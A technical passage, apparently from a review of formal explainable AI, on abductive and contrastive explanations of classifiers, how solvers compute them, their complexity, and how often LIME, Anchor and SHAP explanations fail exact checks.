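A prime implicant of a condition is a minimal list of facts, joined by "and", that implies it. A prime implicate is a minimal list of alternatives, joined by "or", that follows from it. The complete reason above has two prime implicants, "x1 = 0 and x4 = 1" and "x3 = 1 and x4 = 1", which correspond to the two AXps. Its prime implicates are "x4 = 1" and "x1 = 0 or x3 = 1", which correspond to the two CXps. Darwiche calls the prime implicants sufficient reasons and the prime implicates necessary reasons. Both lists describe the same condition, and the duality between them resembles multiplying out brackets in algebra.

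A necessary reason can contain several features, none of which is necessary on its own. The decision can stay the same when either x1 or x3 changes, but it is guaranteed only if at least one of them keeps its value.

CXps are always prime implicates of the complete reason, but only some are prime implicates of the class as a whole. Marques-Silva's statement that CXps are not prime implicates of the model is therefore consistent with Darwiche, because the two are describing different formulas. Class 1 contains ten inputs, and the complete reason covers only six of them. All six have x4 = 1, but (0, 1, 0, 0) is also in class 1, so "x4 = 1" is an implicate of the complete reason and not of the class. The CXp {1,3} is a prime implicate of both, because "x1 = 0 or x3 = 1" holds for all ten inputs. AXps are prime implicants of both formulas.

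### What a contrastive explanation leaves out

Freeing a binary feature is equivalent to changing it, because it has only one other value. When features have more than two possible values, a CXp shows that some change to its features would change the classifier's decision, but it doesn't specify which change.

Darwiche illustrates this with a patient named Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. A disease classifier outputs "yes" for her. Her weight and blood type together form a CXp. Weight has two other values (underweight and normal) and blood type has three (B, AB and O), so there are six ways to change both. Only three of them change the output: normal weight with type AB or O, and underweight with type O. Darwiche also defines a more general kind of necessary reason, whose conditions can list several values, and any violation of such a reason changes the class.

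A CXp doesn't guarantee a particular new class either. In another of Darwiche's examples, a bank can approve a large loan, approve a small loan or decline. An applicant who got the small loan and asks what would have to change might receive a CXp whose features can change the decision only to a refusal. Merging "small loan" and "declined" into one class before computing the explanation fixes this, because any change of class then means a large loan.

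A counterfactual explanation gives the new values, as in "if your weight were normal and your blood type were O, the answer would be no." On the standard philosophical account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. In their paper on formal counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues apply this account to classifiers by treating inputs as worlds and measuring distance by the number of changed features. A closest-world explanation lists every input of another class that is as near to the instance as possible. In the running example, the only such input is (0, 0, 1, 0), which is one change away. The CXp {1,3} is not used because its witness is two changes away.

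Such lists can be very long. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to compute them for 3,755 decisions of boosted-tree models, with a limit of five minutes per decision, and ran out of time on 428. The completed lists had a median of 19 inputs, and the longest had 17,697.

They propose a more compact form, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It has three parts: a set of features to change, a witness that supplies their new values, and a support, which is a set of features that must keep their old values. Fixing the changed and supporting features guarantees the new class, whatever values the remaining features take. The definition combines "there is a witness", from the definition of a CXp, with "for every input", from that of an AXp, in that order.

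The two CXps of the running example lead to quite different counterfactuals:

| Change | Keep | Free to vary | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| x4 to 0 | x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | x3 | 0 |
| x1 to 1, x3 to 0 | nothing | x2, x4 | 0 |

Feature 2 is irrelevant to the original decision but indispensable in the first row, because if x4 is changed to 0 and x2 is allowed to become 1, the class could go back to 1.

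Every CXp can be turned into a counterfactual of this kind by finding an AXp for its witness. Because the CXp is minimal, restoring any one changed feature to its old value brings back the old class. Each changed feature is therefore necessary for the witness's class, meaning it belongs to every AXp for the witness. The remaining features of the chosen AXp form the support. Ignatiev and colleagues also prove that the minimal sets of features to change are exactly the CXps, so the new form adds only the values and the support.

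On the boosted trees, the formal method's counterfactuals changed two features on average, with a median of one, and their supports averaged about eight features. DiCE, a tool for finding counterfactual inputs, changed 2.3 features on average when asked for a single counterfactual. The formal method changed no more features than DiCE in 87% of cases. DiCE could change fewer in the rest because a CXp is subset-minimal but not always the smallest.

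### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input very close to the instance, usually within a set distance, that the classifier assigns to another class. For images, the distance bound may allow a slight change to every pixel at once, whereas a CXp allows any change to its own features and none to the others.

The features in which an adversarial example differs from the instance always form a weak contrastive explanation, because changing them to the example's values changes the prediction. A contrastive explanation (CXp) doesn't always give an adversarial example, because the point that changes the prediction may be too far from the instance. For example, a loan applicant whose income would have to rise tenfold to change the decision has a CXp, but hardly an adversarial example.

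Contrastive explanations and adversarial examples coincide if distance means the number of changed features. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows how to turn a contrastive set of a given size into an adversarial example within that distance, and vice versa. The size of the smallest contrastive explanation (CXp) is therefore the distance to the nearest input of another class.

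Distance-restricted explanations only consider inputs within a stated distance of the instance. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) observes that every distance-restricted CXp has a corresponding adversarial example. A distance-restricted AXp is a minimal set of features that, when fixed, rules out every adversarial example within the distance. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves that the hitting-set duality also holds for these explanations. If there are no adversarial examples within the distance, the empty set is the only AXp and there are no CXps.

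### About one instance, true everywhere

An AXp X for one instance is also an AXp for every input with the same values on the features in X. Whether a set of features is sufficient depends only on the instance's values on those features, so X is sufficient for all of these inputs. They also share their values on every subset of X, so no proper subset is sufficient for any of them, and X is still minimal. In the running example, "x1 = 0 and x4 = 1" is an AXp for four inputs.

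Those four inputs can still differ in their other explanations. One of them, (0, 1, 0, 1), has the AXps {1,4} and {1,2}. For this input, feature 2 is relevant and feature 3 is not, the opposite of the original instance.

CXps don't transfer in this way, because their definition uses the instance's values on all features outside the set. Changing x4 in (0, 1, 0, 1) leaves the class at 1, so {4} is not a CXp for that instance, even though it is one for the original. A CXp is still exact, and it depends on the classifier itself rather than on a local approximation of it.

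### Is it really abduction?

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) dispute the name "abductive" for AXps. They wrote in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* that "the term abduction is misused", because abduction in logic is not tied to a sample point, whereas an AXp can only repeat the instance's own values. If the features are real numbers, a rule such as "income is exactly 41,250" covers a region with no volume.

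The same research group makes its case more fully in a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*. They define abduction as the search for any formula that is consistent with a background theory and, together with it, implies an observation. For a classifier, the theory describes the classifier and the observation is the class. Their example is a small neural network with three features, each between 0 and 4, and the instance (1, 1, 3). The AXp is "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3", which covers a line in the feature space. The formula "x1 + x3 ≥ 4" also guarantees the class, and it covers a solid prism that contains the line.

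Marques-Silva calls the objection a "disconcerting qualm" and answers it with a definition from a 1995 paper by Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob. In that definition, an abduction problem has a fixed set of hypotheses, and a solution is a subset of them that is consistent with the theory and implies the observation. If the hypotheses are "x1 has the instance's value", "x2 has the instance's value" and so on, the solutions are exactly the sufficient sets, and the subset-minimal solutions are the AXps.

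Marques-Silva has the better argument for calling AXps abductive. They restrict the answer to the instance's values, which is a choice of hypotheses that the 1995 definition expressly allows. The Lugano group's own formal account also treats AXps as a restricted case of abduction, so the term still applies. By September 2026, the group's wording was milder. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) say in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that earlier methods address "special cases of the logical concept of abduction".

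AXps differ from abduction in the everyday sense. A doctor who infers a disease from symptoms is guessing at something unknown, and the guess may conflict with other facts. In an AXp, every hypothesis is already known to be true of the instance, so the consistency requirement can never fail. Computing an AXp means finding which of the known facts matter.

The group's other complaint is about what AXps can express, and it applies whatever they are called. An AXp fixes features individually, so it cannot state that a high value of x1 makes up for a low value of x3, as "x1 + x3 ≥ 4" does.

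## How is a formal explanation computed, and what does it cost?

A formal explainer encodes the classifier as constraints, then queries a solver about one set of features after another until it finds an explanation. The number of solver calls and the difficulty of each depend heavily on the kind of model and the kind of explanation.

### Turning a model into constraints

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, encoded boosted trees, one of the most widely used kinds of model. A boosted-tree classifier has one or more decision trees for each class, with a number at every leaf. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and its score for a class is the sum of the numbers at the leaves it reaches in that class's trees. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

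Their illustration sorts animals into seven classes and has one tree per class, each with a single test:

| Class | Test | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| amphibian | has a tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| bird | has feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| bug | has six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| fish | has fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| invertebrate | has a backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| mammal | gives milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
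| reptile | is venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The encoding has a true-or-false variable for each feature, a number for the output of each tree and a number for the score of each class. The constraints are:

- The conditions along a path imply the number at its leaf. The amphibian tree gives "tail → output = −0.0547" and "no tail → output = 0.0079".
- The score of each class is the sum of its trees' outputs.
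- Some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one.

To test a set of features, the explainer adds their values as constraints and runs an SMT solver. The set is sufficient if the constraints contradict each other.

A pit viper is venomous, so the model gives "reptile" a score of 0.0290 and every other class less than −0.05. One AXp for this decision contains six features: tail, backbone, and the absence of feathers, milk, fins and six legs. It leaves out "venomous", the only feature that the reptile tree tests, because a non-venomous snake would still score highest for "reptile", at −0.0445. A second AXp, also with six features, includes "venomous" instead of "tail". It can leave out "tail" because a tailless animal scores only 0.0079 for "amphibian", which is below the 0.0290 for "reptile".

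To handle numeric features, Ignatiev and colleagues add a true-or-false variable for each threshold in the trees, such as "age < 40". *Beyond Explaining Predictions* writes the comparisons directly into the path conditions.

A random forest classifies by majority vote, so its encoding needs no decimal numbers. The encoding has a variable for each tree, which is true when the tree votes for the class, and clauses that count the votes. An ordinary SAT solver can handle it. Later work on boosted trees, surveyed in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), replaced SMT with MaxSAT. A MaxSAT solver looks for the assignment that maximises the total weight of the satisfied clauses. With the leaf numbers as weights, it can find the input that most favours a rival class, and if that input doesn't change the decision, no input does.

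### Finding one explanation

The simplest algorithm starts with every feature fixed and tries to release them one at a time. If the solver finds an input with another class, the explainer fixes the feature again. Otherwise it drops the feature for good. For the instance (0, 0, 1, 1) of the running example, testing the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 goes as follows:

| Feature released | Features still fixed | Input with class 0 | Result |
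|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none | drop 1 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | none | drop 2 |
| 3 | 4 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | keep 3 |
| 4 | 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | keep 4 |

The result is the AXp {3,4}. Testing feature 3 first gives {1,4} instead. Feature 3 can be dropped because the class can't change while features 1, 2 and 4 are fixed. Feature 1 must then stay, because freeing it too would allow (1, 0, 0, 1), which has a different class. Feature 2 can be dropped, but feature 4 must stay because (0, 0, 1, 0) has class 0. Features tested early are more likely to be dropped, so a user who would rather not see a certain feature in the explanation can have it tested first.

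One pass through the features is enough. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so a feature that can't be dropped while many others are fixed still can't be dropped when fewer are. An instance with n features therefore takes n oracle calls. The current set is sufficient at every step, so if the solver takes too long on one feature, the explainer can keep that feature and move on. The final set may then contain an unnecessary feature, but it is still guaranteed to be sufficient.

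To find a CXp, the explainer reverses this process. It starts with every feature free and tries to fix them one at a time, leaving a feature free only if fixing it would rule out every change of class. In the running example, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives {4}, while fixing feature 4 first gives {1,3}. Any counterexample the solver returns shows that the class can still change with all the features on which it agrees with the instance fixed. The explainer can therefore fix all those features at once, which often lets it skip steps.

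### Listing every explanation

To list all the AXps and CXps of a decision, explainers usually adapt MARCO, an algorithm for analysing contradictory sets of constraints. It proposes a set of features to fix, checks whether the set is sufficient, and uses the answer to rule out other sets. On the running example it could go like this:

1. Fix nothing. The class can change, and shrinking the set of free features gives the CXp {4}. Every later proposal must contain 4.
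2. Fix {4}. The class can still change, which gives the CXp {1,3}. Every later proposal must also contain 1 or 3.
3. Fix {1,4}. This is sufficient, and the deletion algorithm confirms that it is an AXp. No later proposal may contain both 1 and 4.
4. Fix {3,4}. This is the other AXp. No later proposal may contain both 3 and 4.
5. No set meets all four conditions, so both lists are complete.

The algorithm can't stop before it has found every AXp and CXp. An AXp that it hasn't found yet shares a feature with every CXp and contains no other AXp, so it meets all the conditions and can still be proposed. The complement of a CXp that it hasn't found also meets the conditions and can still be proposed.

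Listing every explanation of a decision is difficult because there can be a huge number of them. Suppose that a classifier has 16 yes-or-no features and gives class 1 when at least eight of them are "yes". If all 16 are "yes", any eight features form an AXp, so there are 12,870 AXps. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) lists explanations with a different kind of solver, designed to return every solution of a set of logical rules. Its averages for random forests cover only the instances for which the solver completed the full list.

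### Finding the smallest explanation

The deletion algorithm can return an AXp that is larger than necessary. In the university admissions example, the applicant has all four qualifications, and experience and grades together guarantee admission. If the algorithm tests experience first, it drops that feature, because the other three also guarantee admission, and it then has to keep all three.

A smallest AXp can be found with hitting sets. The explainer collects CXps and repeatedly computes a smallest set that shares a feature with each one found so far. If this set is sufficient, it is a smallest AXp, because every AXp has to hit all of these CXps and no smaller set does. If it isn't sufficient, the features outside it contain a new CXp, which joins the collection. In the admissions example:

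1. Fixing nothing leads to the CXp {experience, grades}.
2. Experience hits it, but fixing experience alone isn't sufficient, which leads to {first application, grades}.
3. Grades hits both, but isn't sufficient either, which leads to {experience, first application}.
4. No single feature hits all three. Experience and grades together do, and they are sufficient.

The search found the answer after three of the five CXps, but in the worst case the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features. To show that an AXp is smallest, the explainer must rule out every smaller set, including sets that share no features with it. The deletion algorithm avoids this exponential growth because it needs to rule out only the sets formed by removing one feature from its current set.

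Finding a smallest AXp belongs to a higher complexity class than checking one set of features. Checking one set means answering "is there an input that...?", which suits a SAT solver. Finding a smallest AXp means answering "is there a set of at most k features such that every input...?", which has a "for every" nested inside a "there is". For boosted trees and neural networks, this question is hard for the class Σ₂ᴾ, which experts believe is strictly harder than NP.

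A smallest CXp is easier to find than a smallest AXp, since a single input of another class is enough to establish a CXp. The explainer can use a MaxSAT solver to find one that keeps as many of the instance's values as possible.

Deciding whether a feature is relevant can also involve nested questions. For random forests, Marques-Silva reports that guessing a set of features and learning from each counterexample is orders of magnitude faster than giving the whole question to a solver built for nested questions.

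Ignatiev and colleagues measured the difference on boosted trees with 50 trees per class, each of depth three, using the SMT solver Z3. In these runs, the deletion algorithm tested the features of an Anchor rule last. The table gives the average time in seconds:

| Dataset | Features | Subset-minimal AXp | Smallest AXp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 9 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| COMPAS reoffending scores | 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
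| Adult income | 12 | 0.41 | 1.58 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| German credit | 21 | 8.26 | 63.02 |

The extra time reduced the average explanation from 9.0 features to 6.3 on the German credit data, but only from 4.2 to 3.9 on the income data. A smallest AXp may therefore be worth a minute's wait for one disputed loan, but probably not for thousands of routine decisions.

### Compiling the model once

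A solver starts from scratch for each decision it explains. The alternative is to compile the whole classifier once into a form that makes explanations easier to compute, such as the decision diagrams Shih and colleagues used.

Shih and colleagues tested the method on a naive Bayes classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. There are 65,536 possible voting records, but the diagram needed only 630 nodes. Computing all the AXps of a decision then took about 0.02 seconds. One Republican's record had 30 AXps, the shortest of which contained nine votes. Over all possible records, the classifier had 506 different AXps.

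The diagrams aren't always so small. Shih and colleagues proved that compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard. For latent-tree classifiers, which add hidden variables between the class and the features, their bound on the diagram's size grows exponentially with three-quarters of the number of variables.

Random forests are harder to compile because their trees vote. With 51 trees and two classes, a class needs at least 26 votes, and there are about 250 trillion ways to choose 26 trees out of 51. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, avoid listing them by using a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that sorts any list. They write each tree's vote as a formula over the features. Comparing two votes then produces two formulas, an "or" that is true if at least one tree votes for the class and an "and" that is true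 if both do. Once the network has sorted all 51 votes, its 26th output is a formula for the majority decision.

Ji and Darwiche build a decision graph from this formula that gives the complete reason for any decision in time proportional to the graph's size. All the AXps and CXps can be derived from the complete reason, as can every way of changing the decision with the fewest feature changes. The usual SAT encoding can't be used for this because it contains extra variables for counting votes, so it isn't a formula over the features alone. Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that their compilation takes more computation than running a solver and that solver-based methods can handle forests with more trees. Compilation suits a modest-sized model whose owner expects to ask many questions about it.

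### Which models are easy to explain?

For some families of models, an explainer can find an AXp without a SAT solver and in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

**Decision trees.** To check a set of features, the explainer tests whether every path to another class contradicts at least one of the fixed values. The running example has two paths to class 0. The path x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x4 = 0 differs from the instance only on feature 4, and the path x1 = 1, x3 = 0 differs on features 1 and 3, so the two CXps are {4} and {1, 3}. In general, each path to another class gives one weak CXp, and the minimal ones are all the CXps of the decision. A decision can therefore never have more CXps than the tree has leaves, although it may have many more AXps.

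**Naive Bayes and linear classifiers.** These classifiers add up a contribution from each feature and compare the total with a threshold. The method in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, by Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, starts with every feature at its worst value for the decision. It then restores the features' actual values, largest contribution first, until they guarantee the decision. For example, the admissions classifier admits an applicant whose log-odds are at least zero. With all four qualifications missing, the log-odds are −8.68. Restoring good grades adds 5.57 and restoring experience adds 5.38, for a total of about 2.3. The other two features would add 2.23 and 1.33. Grades and experience are therefore sufficient for admission, and no smaller set is, because the method restores the largest contributions first.

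Sorting the contributions takes most of the time, so even a smallest AXp is quick to compute here. The method can also list all the AXps with only a short wait between them. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends the greedy approach to some additive models that give each feature a curve instead of a fixed weight. The main difficulty is then finding each curve's highest and lowest points.

In a **monotonic classifier**, raising a feature's value never lowers the class. To check whether fixing a set of features guarantees the class, the explainer runs the classifier twice, first with all the free features at their lowest values and then with them at their highest. If both runs give the same class, so does every input in between. The explainer needs to know that the classifier is monotonic and the range of each feature, but it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

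Random forests and boosted trees have no such shortcut. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compared single models with ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. Their results include earlier ones by other researchers:

| Task | One decision tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear classifier | Ensemble of linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
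| Check that a set is sufficient | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest CXp | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest AXp | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Exact SHAP score | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

A coNP-complete problem is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as counting a formula's solutions. Experts believe that neither kind of problem can be solved in polynomial time.

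The problems remain hard even when every tree has a constant size, but they get easier with fewer trees. An explainer can then try every combination of one leaf per tree and check whether any input reaches all of those leaves. With k trees of m leaves each, there are m^k combinations, so three trees with eight leaves each give 512. When the number of trees is fixed, every task in the table therefore takes polynomial time, except finding a smallest AXp. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones. Limiting the number of models helps less in ensembles of linear classifiers, where checking a set is hard with just two classifiers and finding a smallest AXp is Σ₂ᴾ-hard with five.

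These results describe the worst case, and real models are often much easier. Fifty trees with eight leaves each have about 10^45 combinations of leaves, but Ignatiev and colleagues' solver found most subset-minimal AXps for models of this size in under a second on average, because it could discard huge numbers of combinations at once. This doesn't always work as well, as the time on the German credit data shows. In a map of progress in the field, Marques-Silva lists random forests, boosted trees and decision lists (chains of if-then rules) as hard in theory but practical to explain. Bayesian networks in general are hard in practice too. Neural networks are also hard, and explainers for them have made progress mostly by restricting the guarantee to inputs near the instance.

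### Is sampling cheaper?

LIME, KernelSHAP and Anchor can each explain a random forest or a neural network with the same program, while a formal explainer usually needs a new encoding for each model family. Users of LIME and KernelSHAP can also limit the running time by choosing how many samples to use, whereas a solver's running time is hard to predict.

But sampling takes little computation partly because it only estimates the answer. Computing exact SHAP scores can be harder than finding an AXp. For a linear classifier, finding even a smallest AXp takes little more work than sorting a list, while computing the exact SHAP score of the predicted class is #P-complete. One reason is that finding an AXp requires only the worst case for each feature, whereas a SHAP score depends on how many inputs fall on each side of the threshold. Bassan and colleagues give a method for computing exact SHAP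 scores that is fast when the weights are small whole numbers.

SHAP is easier to compute exactly when it explains the model's numerical score instead of its class. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that exact SHAP scores take polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that output a number, provided that the features are independent. A boosted-tree score is a sum over trees, and the SHAP scores for a sum are the sums of the SHAP scores for its parts, so TreeSHAP can be both fast and exact by handling each tree separately. Once the ensemble converts the sum into a class, the trees can no longer be handled separately and the problem becomes hard. Comparing TreeSHAP with an AXp on boosted trees is therefore slightly unfair to the AXp, which has to explain the class.

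The time needed to compute exact SHAP scores also depends on how SHAP fills in unknown features. When the distribution is a real dataset, exact scores for a single decision tree take polynomial time if SHAP fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, as KernelSHAP does. Computing them is NP-hard if SHAP uses the conditional expectation in Lundberg and Lee's definition. For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues found that even the simplest version, which takes the unknown values from one reference input, is intractable. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) extends exact computation to tensor networks, which are models built from linked arrays of numbers. It uses the link between these models and neural networks with two-valued weights to identify the neural network's width as the main obstacle.

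Anchor's guarantee, for example that 95% of matching inputs get the same class, can be harder to check exactly than a guarantee that all of them do. One counterexample is enough to refute the stronger guarantee, but checking the weaker one exactly requires counting inputs, which Anchor avoids by sampling. For a linear classifier, Bassan and colleagues list checking sufficiency (that every matching input gets the class) as polynomial and computing the exact share as #P-complete. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding probabilistic explanations is also hard for tree ensembles and neural networks.

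It is also possible to apply the formal definitions to a sample. The explainer runs the model on a set of inputs, or uses the training data, and requires the explanation to hold only for those. Marques-Silva gives an example with seven inputs, where the instance is (1, 1, 1, 1) with class 1 and four of the other inputs have class 0:

| Input with class 0 | Features that differ from the instance |
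|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1, 4 |

The minimal sets in the right-hand column, {1,2} and {1,4}, are the CXps, and their minimal hitting sets, {1} and {2,4}, are the AXps. The sampled inputs play the same role as the paths of a decision tree, so finding one AXp and listing all the CXps both take polynomial time for any model. Finding a smallest AXp is still NP-hard. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but its guarantee covers only the inputs in the sample.

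## How often do heuristic explanations fail the whole-space test?

A solver that computes abductive explanations can also check explanations from other tools. It fixes the values of the features in the explanation and searches for an input that the classifier assigns to another class. If it finds one, those features don't guarantee the decision.

Ignatiev and colleagues' small zoo model classes the pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor explained the decision with the rule "no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins". But a toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, and the model classes it as an amphibian. The toad scores 0.0079 for "amphibian" because it has no tail, and only −0.0445 for "reptile" because it isn't venomous. Birds meet the four conditions too, and feathers give "bird" a score of 0.2853, far above the highest possible score for "reptile", 0.0290.

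No tree in the model tests for hair or teeth, so half of the rule does not affect the decision. The other half, no milk and no fins, leaves five of the model's seven features free: tail, feathers, six legs, backbone and venom. Treated as yes-or-no features, these have 32 combinations, and only three give "reptile". The animal must have a backbone and at least one of tail and venom, and must not have feathers or six legs. If every combination counts equally, the rule's precision is about 9%. Anchor's estimate can be much higher, because Anchor copies the free features from real animals, many of which have a backbone and a tail. The model classes an elephant as a reptile, for instance, if its entry for milk is changed to "no".

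Adding "no hair" to a rule can't change its true precision under this kind of sampling, so Anchor probably included the condition because of noise in its search. *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of Anchor on text, reports a similar case, in which the word "indie" appeared in four anchors for a model that didn't depend on it. The search procedure is probably the cause there too, since an exhaustive search would provably never include such a word.

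The pit viper's first AXp (tail, backbone, and no feathers, milk, fins or six legs) is easy to check by hand. Fixing these features settles the score of every class except "reptile". The highest of those scores is −0.0537, for "mammal", and "reptile" scores −0.0445 even without venom, so "reptile" always wins. All six features are needed, because changing any one of them in a non-venomous animal lifts another class above −0.0445. Removing the tail raises "amphibian" to 0.0079, removing the backbone raises "invertebrate" to 0.1088, and each of the other four changes raises some class even higher.

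### Validating, repairing and refining

Ignatiev and colleagues built this check into a tool called XPlainer, which handles an explanation from another tool in two steps:

1. **Validate.** One oracle call establishes whether the named features are sufficient. If they aren't, the solver returns a counterexample, such as the toad.
2. **Repair or refine.** If the features are not sufficient, XPlainer runs the deletion algorithm on the whole instance but tests the named features last, which makes them more likely to survive. If they are sufficient, it runs the algorithm on the named features alone, to see whether any can go.

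The repaired rule for the pit viper keeps "no milk" and "no fins", drops hair and teeth, and adds the other four features. Repair always produces an AXp, but not always the one closest to the original rule, which would probably be much harder to find.

An explanation that fails validation counts as incorrect. One that passes counts as redundant if it can be shortened and correct if it can't.

For LIME and SHAP, the result can depend on how many of the top-scoring features the researcher tests. In the running example, SHAP's scores for x4, x3, x2 and x1 were 7/24, 1/8, −1/12 and 1/24. When the features are ranked by absolute score, the top one gives {4}, which is incorrect, the top two give {3,4}, which is correct, and the top three give {2,3,4}, which is redundant.

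### Five datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues applied the procedure to the boosted-tree models, with 50 trees per class, on which they also timed the search for AXps. Three of their five datasets (income, Lending Club loans and recidivism) came from the original Anchor experiments, and they prepared the data in the same way. The other two, COMPAS and German credit, are standard in research on algorithmic fairness. They explained the decision for every distinct row, 15,467 in all. In 2020, Ignatiev, in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, added figures for SHAP. Each cell below gives the percentages of incorrect, redundant and correct explanations, in that order:

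| Dataset | Decisions | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 5,579 | 61.3 / 7.9 / 30.8 | 80.5 / 1.6 / 17.9 | 70.7 / 10.2 / 19.1 |
| Lending Club loans | 4,414 | 24.0 / 0.4 / 75.6 | 3.0 / 0.0 / 97.0 | 17.0 / 2.5 / 80.5 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1 / 4.6 / 1.3 | 99.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 85.9 / 7.9 / 6.2 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 71.9 / 20.6 / 7.5 | 84.4 / 1.7 / 13.9 | 60.4 / 27.8 / 11.8 |
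| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3 / 14.6 / 0.1 | 99.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 63.0 / 37.0 / 0.0 |

Across all decisions, about 64% of Anchor's explanations were incorrect, compared with 61% of LIME's and 58% of SHAP's. The error rate depended far more on the dataset than on the tool. Anchor's explanations were almost always correct for the Lending Club loans but almost always incorrect for German credit.

The sizes of the explanations account for much of this difference. The next table gives the average number of features in Anchor's rules and in the AXps, along with average times in seconds:

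| Dataset | Features | Anchor rule | Subset-minimal AXp | Smallest AXp | LIME time | Anchor time | Time to validate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Lending Club loans | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| COMPAS | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| German credit | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 1.33 |

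On the German credit data, the smallest AXp always had at least three features, so an Anchor rule with one or two features could not pass. On the recidivism data, it always had at least four, while Anchor's rules averaged 3.3. Anchor stops adding conditions once a rule's estimated precision is high enough, which usually happens well before the rule is sufficient. On the Lending Club data, one or two features are usually enough to determine the decision, so Anchor's short rules are mostly correct.

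This also means that fixing Anchor's rules would make them longer. A guaranteed explanation of a German credit decision needs about six features at best.

On four of the five datasets, validating a rule took less time than Anchor had needed to produce it. Running Anchor on an income decision, checking the rule and repairing it took under a second. On the German credit data, the same sequence took about ten seconds, most of it for the repair. Ignatiev and colleagues recommend XPlainer for assessing other tools on small and medium-sized models, but they name scalability as its main weakness.

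### How common are the exceptions?

In this test, a single counterexample makes a rule incorrect, even if the rule holds for every other input. The percentages above therefore don't measure how many exceptions each rule has.

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured this for a different kind of classifier, the binarized neural network, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. The weights and activations of such a network can only be −1 or 1, so a formula with true-or-false variables can describe it exactly. The largest formula in the study had about 75,000 variables and 290,000 clauses. They added the conditions of an Anchor rule to the formula and used a model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. They ran the counter once for all inputs that match the rule and once for the matching inputs that the network puts in the same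 class as the explained instance. Dividing the second count by the first gives the rule's precision when every matching input has equal weight.

They did this for 300 randomly chosen inputs from each of three datasets, with Anchor's threshold at its default of 95%. The averages were:

| Dataset | Anchor's estimate | Counted over all inputs | Counted near the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
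| Lending Club loans | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On the income data, a third of the inputs matching the rule got the other class. The rules held more often among inputs near the instance, but none of the averages reached 95%. "Near" was defined broadly, to include any input that differs from the instance in up to half of the features outside the rule.

The counts are approximate. At the settings used, the counter guarantees only that each count has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. Dividing one such count by another could give 0.67 even if the true precision were 1, so the guarantee alone doesn't show that it is below 1. In practice the error is much smaller, about 4% in earlier studies. If both counts were off by that much in opposite directions, the true precision for the income data would be at most about 0.72,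 still far below 0.99.

Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchor's estimates are often unrealistically high. This doesn't quite follow, because Anchor samples from real data, while the counter weights every combination equally. As with the rule "x4 = 1" in the running example, a rule's precision can differ between distributions, so Anchor's 0.99 could be accurate for the inputs it samples. The counts do establish that this 0.99 can't be applied to the whole feature space.

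### Is it a fair test?

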